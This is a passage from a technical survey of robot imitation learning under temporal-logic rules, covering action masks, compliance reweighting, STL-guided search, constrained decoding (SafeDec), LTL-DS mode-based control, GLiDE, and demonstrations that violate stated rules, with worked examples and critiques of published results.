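When moves are random, the program checks a "never" rule by instead starting with all pairs outside the fail state and repeatedly removing any pair where every action has some chance of leading out of the remaining set. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) treat the environment as an opponent and call the set of states from which the agent can always succeed the winning region. They prove that their shield always leaves at least one action, as long as the environment behaves as assumed. However, the winning region may be empty. If every move from J had a one per cent chance of putting the robot in the ward, no mask could guarantee that the robot sanitises first.

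### "Never" and "eventually"

A mask can stop the robot from breaking a rule, but it cannot make the robot finish a task. For example, it never blocks the earlier policy that always chooses H, because the delivery is still possible after each move. Georgescu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. Under their shield, "eventually" goals remain achievable from every state the agent visits, but the shield does not make the agent achieve them.

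If the clone samples its actions at random and gives every allowed action a positive probability, the masked robot will reach acceptance with probability 1, provided that moves are deterministic and the product is finite. Some sequence of allowed actions always leads to acceptance, and the robot will eventually take one, though it may take a very long time. If the clone instead always picks its most probable action, the robot may loop forever without reaching acceptance.

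A deadline makes an "eventually" rule enforceable, because a robot can break "deliver within 20 moves" in finite time. The product must then also include a count of the remaining moves. At (J, q1), another trip to the sanitiser and a delivery take three moves, so the mask forbids H when fewer than three remain. The robot may still delay the delivery until the deadline.

*Follow the STARs* (2025) goes further by enforcing rules that require an already learned policy to reach a goal again and again, without end. Its post-shield uses strategy templates, which condense infinitely many successful strategies into one structure. The template marks where in a known transition graph the agent must make progress, so the shield can check the agent's history for neglected goals.

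### Weighting actions by later compliance

A mask treats all allowed actions alike, even if the clone would nearly always break the rule after one of them. An alternative is to multiply each action's probability by the probability that the unmodified clone would comply afterwards. That is the satisfaction probability x from the product. For deterministic moves, if action a leads from y to y′, the reweighted policy is

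$$\pi_{\text{rew}}(a\mid y)=\frac{\pi(a\mid y)\,x(y')}{x(y)},\qquad x(y)=\sum_b\pi(b\mid y)\,x(y'_b)$$

where y′_b is the pair that action b leads to.

This policy changes the clone's behaviour as little as possible, in the following sense. Let P(τ) be the probability of a whole trajectory τ under the clone. With deterministic moves, it is the product of the action probabilities along τ. We want a distribution Q that contains only compliant trajectories and is as close as possible to P. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far Q is from P:

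$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\log\frac{Q(\tau)}{P(\tau)}$$

It is zero if the two are equal and large if Q often produces trajectories that are rare under P. Write x₀ for the clone's satisfaction probability from the initial state, and let P_C(τ) = P(τ)/x₀ for compliant trajectories and 0 for the others. This is the clone's own distribution, conditioned on compliance. Substituting P = x₀P_C gives, for every compliant Q,

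$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_C)-\log x_0$$

The last term does not depend on Q, and the first reaches its minimum of zero at Q = P_C. The reweighted policy produces exactly this distribution. Along a compliant trajectory, each factor x(y′) cancels with the denominator of the next step, and x is 1 at the end, so the trajectory's probability is P(τ)/x₀.

Suppose a clone enters corridor A with probability 0.6 and corridor B with probability 0.4, and then complies with the rule with probability 0.1 in A and 0.9 in B. Reweighting each choice by its probability of compliance gives A a probability of 0.06/0.42 = 0.143 and B a probability of 0.36/0.42 = 0.857. A mask leaves 0.6 and 0.4 unchanged, because compliance is still possible in both corridors.

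If each corridor contains one further choice and all moves are deterministic, the robot obeys the rule every time under both methods. But with the mask, it enters corridor A in 60 per cent of runs and is then forced into a move that the clone makes only one time in ten. The divergence from the clone is 1.42 with the mask and 0.87 with reweighting.

Reweighting is harder to compute than a mask because it requires the clone's satisfaction probability from every pair the robot might reach. For a large neural network that takes its whole history as input, this probability must be approximated. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) builds on Ctrl-G, which samples text from a language model conditioned on a constraint. Ctrl-G represents the constraint as an automaton and uses a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of sequences, to make the look-ahead tractable. Meta-Ctrl uses this method to produce robot plans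 with guaranteed valid syntax. With it, an open model with eight billion parameters outscored every model on one planning benchmark's leaderboard, including GPT-4o and others from 2024. The plans are text, however, and a robot must still carry them out.

### Reweighting when outcomes are random

With random outcomes, reweighting no longer guarantees compliance. Suppose a clone is equally likely to choose either of two actions, which lead to compliance with probability 0.2 and 0.8 because of chance events that follow. Reweighting changes the action probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, and the satisfaction probability becomes

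0.2 · 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.68

Always taking the second action would give 0.8.

The derivation fails because conditioning on compliance changes the odds of chance events as well as the odds of actions. One in five of the clone's compliant runs begins with the first action, but in those runs the robot was lucky, and it can't control chance events by choosing the same action. Gleave and Toyer illustrated this mistake with an example of an unreliable shortcut.

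Reweighting still improves on the clone, which complies only half the time. For a single decision, reweighting changes the satisfaction probability from the average of x to the average of x² divided by the average of x, which is never lower. But a designer cannot choose the resulting probability in advance.

To guarantee a compliance threshold λ, one can choose the policy closest to the clone among those that meet it. If q is the probability of the second action, the satisfaction probability in the example is 0.2 + 0.6q, so λ = 0.75 requires q to be at least 0.917. Over many steps, this becomes an optimisation over the whole product, as in the method of Djeumou and colleagues. A tolerance applied at each step would not be enough, because if every choice may lower the best attainable satisfaction probability by up to five per cent, ten choices can lower it by 40 per cent.

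In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) derive a similar weight for vision-language-action policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. They use safety costs instead of temporal-logic rules. With their reward and cost terms set to zero, the weight is the probability that the unmodified policy will complete the task safely after the action. They call an action a "safe dead end" if it looks safe but leaves this policy no chance of completing the task safely, although another controller might still succeed.

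Their exact rule picks the action with the largest product of policy probability and weight, but the problem with chance remains. If the clone chose the first action in the example with probability 0.9, the products would be 0.18 and 0.08, and the rule would pick that action even though it complies only one time in five. Nguyen and colleagues call the underlying distribution a reference and do not claim that it solves the control problem.

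They also tested an approximation that uses simulation. At most once per run, their program simulates four continuations of each of up to three actions and takes the action with the most continuations that complete the task without any safety cost. On a task where the robot must find and fetch an object, the number of runs that succeeded without any safety cost rose from 48 to 52 out of 172, or from 27.9 to 30.2 per cent. Four continuations give only a rough estimate of an action's probability of success, with a standard error of 0.25 if the true probability is 0.5.

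### Signal temporal logic and tree search

LTL propositions are either true or false, so an automaton cannot distinguish a robot that passes a wall at a safe distance from one that nearly touches it. Signal temporal logic (STL) builds its formulas from comparisons of measured quantities, such as "the distance to the wall is more than 0.5 m", and gives its operators time windows. For example, F[0,60] charger means the robot reaches the charger within 60 time steps.

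STL also assigns each trajectory a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the value is the margin by which the formula is satisfied or violated. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the window and "eventually" takes the largest. If a robot's distances from the wall are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7 m, the margins relative to 0.5 m are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.2. "Always more than 0.5 m" therefore has a robustness of −0.2, and "eventually more than 0.5 m" has a robustness of 0.4.

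In *Follow The Rules*, Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues (2022) used robustness to guide a search over a learned policy's actions. They applied this to light aircraft at an airfield without a control tower, where pilots are expected to fly a rectangular pattern before landing but often deviate from it. The demonstrations came from 111 days of transponder recordings at Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport.

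The method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Before each decision, the program simulates many possible flights from the current position and records them in a tree. In each simulated state it takes the action with the highest score:

$$U(s,a)=Q(s,a)+c_1\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}+c_2\,H(s,a)$$

Q is the average value of the simulated flights that took action a in s, based on a map of how often real pilots flew through each place. P is the learned policy's probability for the action, and the N terms count visits, so the middle term favours actions with a high P that the search has rarely tried. H is the average robustness, and c₂ sets its weight. When time runs out, the program picks an action at random, with probability proportional to how often the search tried it. The aircraft has 30 possible manoeuvres, each lasting 20 seconds.

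The landing rule requires the aircraft to pass through three regions in order and remain in the last, which leads to the runway. The take-off rule only requires it to reach a goal region. Aloor and colleagues tested two learned policies on 100 random pairs of start and goal. One was a behaviour clone, and the other, GoalGAIL, was trained by adversarial imitation and also received the goal as an input. The table gives the success rate (the share of flights that reached their goal), followed by the average normalised robustness.

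| Learned policy | Search without the STL term | Search with the STL term |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour clone | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.6 |
| GoalGAIL | 0.1 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 0.8 |

The 60 per cent improvement claimed in the abstract appears to be the rise in GoalGAIL's success rate from 0.1 to 0.7, which is 60 percentage points. With the STL term, GoalGAIL succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of take-offs, depending on the direction, but in only 30 to 80 per cent of landings.

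Part of the gain probably has little to do with traffic rules. For take-offs, the rule is the same as the task, and its robustness measures how close the aircraft came to its goal. Without the STL term, the search got credit for the goal only when a simulated flight reached it. The landing results are better evidence that the rule itself helped.

The method does not guarantee compliance, as the paper acknowledges. The STL term makes the search try compliant manoeuvres more often, but a good enough Q or P can outweigh it, and the final random choice can still select a manoeuvre that breaks the rule.

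### Constrained decoding for robot policies

Many large robot policies choose from a fixed list of actions much as a language model chooses its next word. The network gives each action a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Constrained decoding changes the scores before the policy chooses. Kapoor, Vemprala and Kapoor (2024), in *Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning*, had already combined STL rules with trajectory planning by such networks and reported 74.3 per cent higher rule satisfaction than their baselines.

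*Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) introduced SafeDec and tested it on a robot that had to find objects in simulated houses. One of the three policies tested, SPOC, learned purely by imitating recorded shortest paths. SafeDec uses a simple motion model to predict the state after each candidate action. Its hard version is a one-step mask that sets the logit of any action that would break the rule to minus infinity. Its soft version adds β·exp(αr) to each logit, where r is the robustness of the predicted state and α and β are tuning parameters. The paper compared SafeDec with a simple filter that replaced forbidden actions with a turn on the spot.

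One rule was to avoid forbidden areas of one square metre, and the other was to stay within selected rooms. The table gives the percentage of runs in which SPOC satisfied the rule, followed by the percentage in which it completed the task, over 200 runs.

| Method | Avoid areas | Stay in rooms |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 72.0 / 82.5 | 78.0 / 81.5 |
| Filter with default turn | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 72.0 |
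| SafeDec, hard | 100 / 72.5 | 100 / 76.5 |
| SafeDec, soft | 93.0 / 76.0 | 95.5 / 80.0 |

Under the first rule, task success is ten percentage points lower with the mask, but a run that finds the object by crossing a forbidden area should not count as a success. Only 72.0 per cent of runs without the mask obeyed the rule, so at most that many both obeyed it and found the object, compared with 72.5 per cent with the mask. Under the second rule, the corresponding rates are at most 78.0 per cent without the mask and 76.5 per cent with it. Each rate has a standard error of about three points, so the 0.5-point difference between the filter and the mask under the first rule means little.

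Unlike a light aircraft, the robot can turn on the spot, so it always has an action that keeps it out of a forbidden area. This helps explain why a one-step mask achieved perfect compliance. Kapoor and colleagues also tested errors in the motion model of 1 cm and 1 degree per step, and found only a slight loss of compliance.

They define their ideal as the clone's distribution conditioned on compliance, as derived above, but neither version produces it. The hard version ignores how likely the policy is to comply later. The soft version rewards distance from a forbidden area even when every action is safe. With α = 1, β = 10 and margins in metres, if an action increases the margin from 0 to 0.2 m, its probability rises by a factor of about 9 relative to an action that leaves the margin at 0. When the same increase starts from 1 m, the factor is about 410, so the soft version pushes the robot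 away more strongly the further it is from the area.

The other two policies, PoliFormer and Flare, involved reinforcement learning. Across all three policies and both rules, the hard version lowered task success by 1 to 13.5 points. In *SafeDec*, a summary of the later conference version, Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues state that the soft version stays within 0.5 to 6.5 points of the original success rate. That matches the earlier results for avoiding areas, but Flare lost 9.5 points when it had to stay in selected rooms.

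#### Rules with deadlines

In *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, Yüksel and Aksaray (2026) point out that SafeDec's one-step prediction cannot handle a rule such as "reach a charger within 60 steps". Their method adds a backup controller designed only to satisfy the rule. For each candidate action, a program simulates taking it and then following the backup controller. The mask allows the action if the simulated run satisfies the rule.

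They prove that, among distributions that allow only such actions, this mask gives the one closest to the original policy, again by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Their proof compares distributions over the next action, while the earlier derivation compares distributions over whole runs, so the two results do not contradict each other. If the backup controller could comply from both corridors, their method would leave the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4.

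If the motion model is exact and the backup controller can satisfy the rule from the starting state, every run complies. The backup controller's action always passes the test, so the mask always allows at least one action. But the mask also forbids actions after which a better controller could still satisfy the rule.

In one demonstration, a robot had to find an alarm clock under a rule that required it to dock at a charger within 150 steps for ten steps in a row and never enter the bedroom. Without the rule, the robot went straight to the clock in the bedroom, but with the rule it docked first and then found another clock in the bathroom.

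The main test asked the robot to find a laptop while also visiting three regions within 180 steps and avoiding two others. Yüksel and Aksaray trained backup controllers with two methods, Funnel and TGPO, and ran each combination 200 times. Restricting the policies' actions raised the share of runs that satisfied the rule from 0% to 100%. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot found the laptop.

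| Policy | Unmodified | With Funnel | With TGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC (imitation) | 81.5 | 71.5 | 59.0 |
| PoliFormer (reinforcement learning) | 100 | 97.5 | 85.0 |
| FLaRe (SPOC with further reinforcement learning) | 100 | 99.0 | 95.5 |

Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that TGPO costs more because its controller can still satisfy the rule after fewer of the candidate actions, so the mask blocks more of them.

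### States the demonstrations never covered

A filtered policy can reach states that the demonstrations don't cover. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, attributes this distribution shift to the clone's own errors, but a filter can cause it by blocking the familiar route, even if the clone makes no errors. Policies that take their past actions as input also receive an unfamiliar history.

The SPOC results fit this explanation. SPOC lost 10 to 22.5 points under the rule, while FLaRe, which is SPOC trained further by trial and error, lost 1 to 4.5. Yüksel and Aksaray attribute the difference to the shift in the states the robot encounters. FLaRe was also the better policy without the restriction, so some of its advantage may come from general skill.

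With deterministic moves, reweighting limits this shift. Since Q(τ) is at most P(τ)/x₀, the reweighted policy visits any state at most 1/x₀ times as often as the clone does, or 2.4 times in the corridor example. The mask makes the compliant route through A ten times as common as under the clone. If that route required three successive choices, each of which the clone got right one time in ten, the mask would make it a thousand times as common. The mask therefore makes a network that has hardly ever seen the end of corridor A more likely to end up there without having learned what to do.

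In the extreme case, the clone gives every allowed action a probability of zero. If all ten hospital demonstrations had gone straight to the ward, a clone made by counting would never choose H at (J, q0), so masking W would leave no probability to rescale. The designer would have to add a default, such as choosing uniformly among the allowed actions. The robot would then go to the sanitiser and return to (J, q1), where it would have no data either. If it chose uniformly there too, it would obey the rule but visit the sanitiser twice per delivery on average.

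A robot that gets stuck in unfamiliar states may look safe because it does so little. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with a decoder adapted from SafeDec's soft version. On the fetching task, this decoder reduced the average safety cost of the policy with less safety training from 15.1 to 3.0, but the success rate fell from 48.8 to 30.8 per cent and the runs became 28 per cent shorter. The shorter runs explain only part of the lower cost, since the cost per step also fell, by about 73 per cent. Their own decoder, which intervenes only after signs of trouble such as a repeated failed move, reduced the cost to 10.8 with a success rate of 51.2 per cent.

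A more direct remedy is interactive imitation, in which an expert supplies the right actions for states the learned policy visits. If the filter is active during data collection, the expert's corrections cover the states the filtered robot reaches. But the designer must retrain the policy, and perhaps collect more data, whenever the rule changes.

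## Making learned continuous movements follow the automaton

A mask works on a list of actions, but a policy for a robot arm usually outputs a velocity, which can point in any direction. An automaton can determine which stage of the task should come next, but a separate mechanism has to make the arm reach that stage without entering another on the way.

Wang and colleagues presented *Temporal Logic Imitation* at the Conference on Robot Learning in December 2022. Their example is a robot that has learned from a few demonstrations to scoop soup from one bowl and carry it to another. If someone tips the spoon halfway there, a policy that copies the movement well will return to the demonstrated path and arrive at the second bowl with an empty spoon. Their method, LTL-DS, combines an automaton with a separate movement policy for each stage.

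### Modes and replanning

The stages are called modes. A mode is a set of configurations of the robot and its surroundings that share the same sensor reading. The scooping task has three yes-or-no sensors and four modes:

| Mode | Sensor that is true | Permitted next modes |
|---|---|---|
| a, reaching | none | a, b |
| b, scooping | spoon touches the soup | a, b, c |
| c, transporting | soup is on the spoon | a, b, c, d |
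| d, done | spoon has reached the target | d |

The arm's position alone does not determine the mode, since a level spoon can be full or empty.

Wang and colleagues write the permitted transitions and the goal, GF d, in a fragment of LTL called GR(1). Its formulas have the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the robot behaves as required", and a program can quickly convert them into an automaton that reads the sensors and chooses the next mode. This automaton makes plans, whereas a specification automaton only records progress. The demonstrations all follow the sequence a, b, c, d. If the spoon comes out of the soup empty, the sensors report a instead of c, and the automaton plans a, b, c, d again.

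The formula permits the move from c back to a. A robot that drops the soup and then scoops again departs from its plan but still satisfies the formula. The guarantee below therefore covers recovery, and the robot may spill soup along the way.

### Mode invariance and goal reachability

Suppose the plan calls for mode j after mode i. The movement policy for i needs two properties. Mode invariance means that the robot does not leave i before it enters j. Goal reachability means that it does enter j after a finite time. Together they require that, for every starting state s₀ in mode i,

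$$\exists\,T<\infty:\quad s_T\in j\quad\text{and}\quad s_t\in i\ \text{ for all } 0\le t<T$$

This is the "until" operator again, as in i U j. The published version states the two conditions separately. Read literally, they contradict each other, because the invariance condition keeps the robot in its mode at all later times.

The argument that these properties suffice follows the plan step by step. The robot starts in the plan's first mode. Invariance keeps it from entering any other mode before the second, and reachability ensures that it gets there. The same reasoning applies to each later transition, so the robot passes through exactly the modes in the plan. Whether an LTL formula holds depends only on the trace, so if the plan satisfies the formula, the movement does too. If a push moves the robot into an unplanned mode, the automaton makes a new plan from there, and after the last push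 nothing interrupts the plan.

Both properties are needed. The arm can stop in the middle of a mode if reachability doesn't hold. If invariance doesn't hold, it can leave a mode too early, return when the automaton switches it back to that mode, and leave again at the same place. Wang and colleagues found this loop in simulation when they combined the automaton with unmodified movement policies.

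### Movements that converge

For reachability, LTL-DS uses a form of behaviour cloning that predicts velocity from position and always converges to a chosen point x*, called the attractor:

$$\dot x=\sum_k\gamma_k(x)\,A_k\,(x-x^*),\qquad A_k^{\top}P+PA_k\ \text{negative definite for every } k$$

The positive weights γₖ blend several linear movements, which lets the policy follow a curved path. P is a positive definite matrix, and V(x) = (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*) acts as a squared distance from the attractor. The condition on the matrices Aₖ makes V fall everywhere except at x*, so the arm still converges after a push, though the push may delay it. The learner fits the demonstrations as closely as it can under this condition.

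The attractor for each mode is the average of the points where the demonstrations left that mode, which puts it on the boundary with the next mode. This leaves a small gap in the proof, because the arm can converge to the attractor without ever reaching it. Under ẋ = −x, for example, an arm that starts 50 cm away is within 1 cm after 3.9 seconds but never covers the remaining distance. To enter the next mode in finite time, the arm needs an attractor slightly beyond the boundary or a sensor that switches a little early.

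The condition on V also excludes some movements, such as stirring in circles, because the arm keeps returning to the same points and V therefore cannot keep falling.

### Estimating a boundary from exits

LTL-DS uses premature exits, which the sensors detect, to learn mode boundaries that it is not given in advance. After an exit, the program places a flat cut through the robot's last position inside the mode. The mode's entry point, the attractor and the last inside positions from earlier exits must all lie on the inner side of the cut. Among the cuts that meet these conditions, the program selects the one closest to the attractor.

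The cut is meant to separate the first position outside the mode from those inside, but the published optimisation problem has no constraint that puts the outside position on the outer side of the cut. An implementation should add one or check the result.

The program then changes the velocity near the cut. It splits the velocity f into a part along r, the direction pointing away from the attractor, and a part v parallel to the nearest cut. If the first part points outwards, the program shrinks it:

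$$f=c\,r+v\quad\longrightarrow\quad(1-\Gamma)\,c\,r+v\qquad\text{for } c\ge0$$

Γ grows with distance from the attractor and equals 1 at the cut, so the arm slides along the cut instead of crossing it. For example, suppose the attractor is at (0, 0) and the cut lies along the line y = 1. If Γ is 0.8 and the learned velocity is (−2, 0.4) at the point (0.6, 0.8), then c = 0.5 and the new velocity is (−2.24, 0.08), so the arm approaches the cut at a fifth of its former speed.

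This change preserves convergence because moving along r always increases V, so removing part of that movement can only make V fall faster. An ordinary neural-network clone has no such V. Where its velocity points straight at a cut, the change removes all of that velocity and the arm stops there.

Each cut requires at least one failure, because the robot has to leave the mode before the program can locate the boundary. In the soup task, that means a spill and another attempt. In the invented hospital, it would mean an unsanitised entry into the ward, which no later action can repair. LTL-DS is therefore unsuitable for learning the boundary of a fail state by trial, unless the exits happen in simulation.

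### Experiments with perturbations

The main numerical test used a single simulated mode. Wang and colleagues generated convex regions at random, recorded one to three demonstrations in each and sampled starting points around the demonstrated ones. "Small" and "large" noise had standard deviations of 5 and 30 per cent of the workspace's size. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the attractor without leaving the region.

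| Policy | No noise | Small noise | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network clone | 88.9 | 72.4 | 58.6 |
| Neural-network clone with cuts | 91.9 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
| Convergent policy | 100 | 97.0 | 86.9 |
| Convergent policy with cuts | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The program kept adding cuts until no run left the region, so the perfect scores were measured after the policy had learned from its failures. Four cuts were enough, which is more informative than the scores. With cuts, the clone's remaining failures were runs that never reached the attractor. It also failed on 11.1 per cent of runs that started from demonstrated states, although the paper assumes elsewhere that any cloning method succeeds when undisturbed. The clone was a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and it might have done better with more than three demonstrations.

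For the real scooping task, a Franka arm learned from two demonstrations, with red beads in place of soup. Six people who did not know the system each disturbed it in five trials, some fighting the robot and others helping it. All 30 trials succeeded, where success meant transferring at least one bead after any number of attempts. If the trials were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The bead sensor was either a wrist camera or a person who labelled the mode in real time. These trials had no cloning baseline, so the numerical comparison with cloning covers only the single simulated mode.

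In another test, the arm had to slide an object along an inspection track. A single convergent policy for the whole movement coped with small pushes, but after large ones it went straight to the end point and skipped the inspection. LTL-DS returned to the entrance of the track and tried again. It approximated the track's vertical boundary from four recorded exits and its horizontal boundary from ten.

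The robot can also reuse its movement policies for new tasks. After learning from two demonstrations, one with chicken added to a pot before broccoli and one with the order reversed, it could add only chicken or keep adding chicken forever. The designer only had to edit the permitted transitions, provided the new task used the same modes. Each policy here is specific to a pair of modes, the current one and the next, because the same mode can lead to different next modes.

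### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The theorem claims that LTL-DS satisfies any LTL specification, but its proof relies on the GR(1) fragment. It also assumes the following:

- Every mode is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.
- The number of perturbations is finite.
- A perturbation only leads to modes that occurred in the demonstrations.
- The sensors always report the correct mode.

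The method assumes that each mode is convex, because a flat cut through a non-convex mode can remove a part that the robot needs. The real scooping task did not strictly meet this assumption. Its contact sensor switched when the spoon came within a set distance of the soup bowl's centre, so the reaching mode was the space outside a ball, which is not convex. The method still worked, although the theorem does not cover this case.

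The proof assumes that perturbations don't continue indefinitely. If transporting takes ten seconds and somebody empties the spoon every five seconds, the robot will never finish. The proof also assumes that failures are recoverable, because after a bowl breaks or acid spills, the robot has no demonstrated mode from which to continue.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that suitable modes, formulas and perfect sensors are hard to obtain without expertise, but argue that for well-defined factory tasks this expertise is easier to provide than hundreds of demonstrations. They also describe how a program could write most of the formula by starting with the transitions in the demonstrations and adding any new ones that perturbations cause. This makes recovery possible, but the resulting formula cannot prohibit any transition that has already occurred, even by accident.

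### Learning the modes

Two years later, *Grounding Language Plans in Demonstrations Through Counterfactual Perturbations* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) replaced the hand-built mode sensors with a learned classifier. Its method, GLiDE, uses a language model to name the modes of a task and their permitted order, such as reach, then grasp, then transport. GLiDE then has to learn which states belong to which mode without any labelled states.

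GLiDE gets its evidence by replaying successful demonstrations with deliberate errors. It sends the arm on a detour through a random point, or opens or closes the gripper at a random moment, and records only whether the whole run still succeeds. A detour before the grasp may make no difference, but opening the gripper during transport usually makes the run fail.

The classifier φ assigns each state a probability for each mode. A matrix F contains 0 for each permitted transition and a negative number for each forbidden one, and the score of a step is φ(sₜ)ᵀFφ(sₜ₊₁). Suppose the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.8 to "reach" and 0.2 to "grasp" in one state, then 1 to "transport" in the next. If the entry for moving directly from "reach" to "transport" is −1, and moving from "grasp" to "transport" is permitted, the score is −0.8. Training pushes the score of every step in a successful run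 towards 0 and the total score of a failed run down to −1 or below. The classifier must therefore place the mode boundaries so that each failed run contains a forbidden transition.

In simulated manipulation tasks, the learned modes overlapped with hand-made labels by 83 per cent for both placing a can and lifting a block, and by 67 per cent for fitting a square nut on a peg. Wang, Wang and colleagues then trained a cloned policy for each mode and compared it with a single cloned policy for the whole task. The table gives success rates in per cent, with and without disturbances that randomly moved the arm or opened the gripper.

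| Task | Single clone | Single clone, perturbed | GLiDE | GLiDE, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 93 | 20 | 85 | 40 |
| Lift | 99 | 18 | 99 | 39 |
| Square | 38 | 3 | 25 | 15 |

Under perturbation, GLiDE at least doubled the success rate, but most runs still failed. Without perturbation, it was no better than the single clone, and on two tasks it was worse. Each of its policies also pulled the arm towards the next mode when the arm was far away, so the table does not separate the benefit of this pull from that of knowing the modes.

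In a two-dimensional navigation test with five modes and perturbations, the single clone succeeded in 59.6 per cent of runs, a separate clone for each mode in 75.3 per cent, and a planner that used accurate learned boundaries to avoid forbidden transitions in 97.4 per cent. With only three modes, using a separate clone for each mode did not improve on the single clone.

GLiDE has no equivalent of the convergence theorem, and it needs far more trials than LTL-DS. A real arm that traced coloured regions could reset itself, so it collected 2,000 labelled runs in two hours without supervision. Automatic resets were difficult for scooping marbles, so people had to demonstrate the failures by hand. The result also depends on the language model's plan. When the plan for a five-mode task had only four modes, the classifier missed one of the modes.

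### Repeated movements and deadlines

LTL-DS cannot learn repetitive movements such as wiping. In *Reactive Temporal Logic-based Planning and Control for Interactive Robotic Tasks* (2024), Nawaz, Peng and colleagues use movement policies that follow a moving target, so the path can be a closed loop. Their earlier work learned such movements from three or four demonstrations.

A planner updates the automaton 200 times a second and takes the shortest path to an accepting state under current conditions. A controller calculates the velocity 1,000 times a second by adding the smallest correction that satisfies its constraints. If safety conflicts with tracking the target, safety takes priority. In one trial, a Franka arm wiped a whiteboard, switched to a stain when its camera detected one, and picked up the eraser after a person made the arm drop it.

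The controller also handles deadlines. For "be within 5 cm of the stain in five seconds", it requires the arm to stay inside a ball around the stain that shrinks over time. If the arm starts 50 cm away, the ball's radius is about 36 cm halfway through and 5 cm at the deadline. The published calculation does not limit the correction, so it can produce a speed the arm cannot reach.

Switching between movements weakens the guarantee further. The controller briefly blends the old velocity with the new one to avoid a jerk, and the blend may violate constraints that the new velocity satisfies. Nawaz and colleagues also assume that the robot always has a permitted response to events, and they leave deadlocks to future work.

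### Recent work

Several later methods keep convergent policies but define the stages differently. *Single-Shot Learning of Stable Dynamical Systems for Long-Horizon Manipulation Tasks* (2024) divides long demonstrations into subgoals and learns a convergent policy for each. The objection in *Temporal Logic Imitation* applies here, because a subgoal is a point and doesn't specify where the robot may go on the way. *Zero-Shot Generalization from Motion Demonstrations to New Tasks* (2026) joins pieces of separate demonstrations along the shortest path through a graph, and proves that the combined movement still converges. The robot can then reuse movements in tasks nobody demonstrated, though no temporal-logic formula determines the path.

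*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses the assumption of perfect sensors by checking temporal rules directly on what a robot perceives. On real recordings from DROID, a large dataset of robot manipulation, its monitor identified the order of the phases correctly in four out of five episodes. A replanning automaton given the wrong order would start the wrong movement.

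*RE4* (2026) also uses manipulation modes. It retrieves candidate plans and can filter them. If the filter rejects every candidate, the robot follows the best one anyway, so the filter is not a hard constraint.

Large robot policies have also begun to use temporal logic for their instructions. *STeP* (2026) translates an ordinary-language instruction into signal temporal logic, splits it into subtasks and replans based on the robot's progress. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) gives the formula itself, as a syntax graph, to a network that predicts the next few actions from camera images. The network can learn to follow such formulas, but the design does not force its movements to stay in a mode or reach the next one.

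## Demonstrations that break the stated rules

TiLoIL assumes that imitating the demonstrations is compatible with following the rule. This assumption fails in the hospital example, where two of the ten demonstrations break the rule. A designer who wants to use all ten has to decide how much weight to give those two.

### Finding the violating step

A conflict is a demonstration that takes the specification automaton to the fail state. To check a recording s₀, s₁, …, s_T, a program starts the automaton in q₀ and computes

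$$q_{t+1}=\delta\big(q_t,L(s_t)\big)$$

for each t in turn. The recording is a conflict if some q_{t+1} is the fail state, and the smallest such t is the violating step. For J-W, the automaton reads an empty label at step 0 and {w} at step 1, so the violating step is 1. A recording that stops after J-H-J is unfinished but not a conflict, because a delivery would still fulfil the rule.

The decision that caused a violation may come before the step at which the run fails. In the variant of the hospital with a one-way service corridor C, the run J-C-W fails at step 2. But the robot could no longer comply once it entered C, so the mistake was the move out of J at step 0. A program can find this move by looking for the last pair in the lifted run from which the robot could still comply. Unlike the replay, this search requires a model of the robot's moves.

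### Causes of a conflict

The replay shows where a run broke the rule but not why. The operator in a J-W recording may have forgotten the sanitiser, or an emergency may have justified skipping it. The label may be wrong, for example if w also covers a storeroom next to the ward. Or the operator may never have accepted the rule, perhaps because the packages are sealed. Ten recordings are too few to settle the matter, since two conflicts in ten are compatible with an underlying rate of about 3 to 56 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

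In larger datasets, errors should be scattered, while justified exceptions should cluster in particular circumstances. If most demonstrators break a rule in ordinary conditions, they probably don't accept it as written. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that drivers in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic, often violated both the safe following distance and the speed limit.

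Labelling errors can look like any of these. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated German traffic rules for dual carriageways into LTL and checked them against a public dataset of human driving. The check exposed errors in their predicates, the programs that decide whether a proposition such as "dense traffic" is true. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) judges solid-line crossings by the distance between a vehicle's outer tyre and the line, so an error of a few centimetres in the recorded position could create a false violation or hide a real one.

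### Violation cost

The automaton never leaves the fail state, so it cannot distinguish a run that broke a prohibition once from one that broke it at every step. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, introduced a finer measure, which they call violation cost. It is the smallest discounted number of time steps that one would have to delete from a run τ for the rest to satisfy the formula φ:

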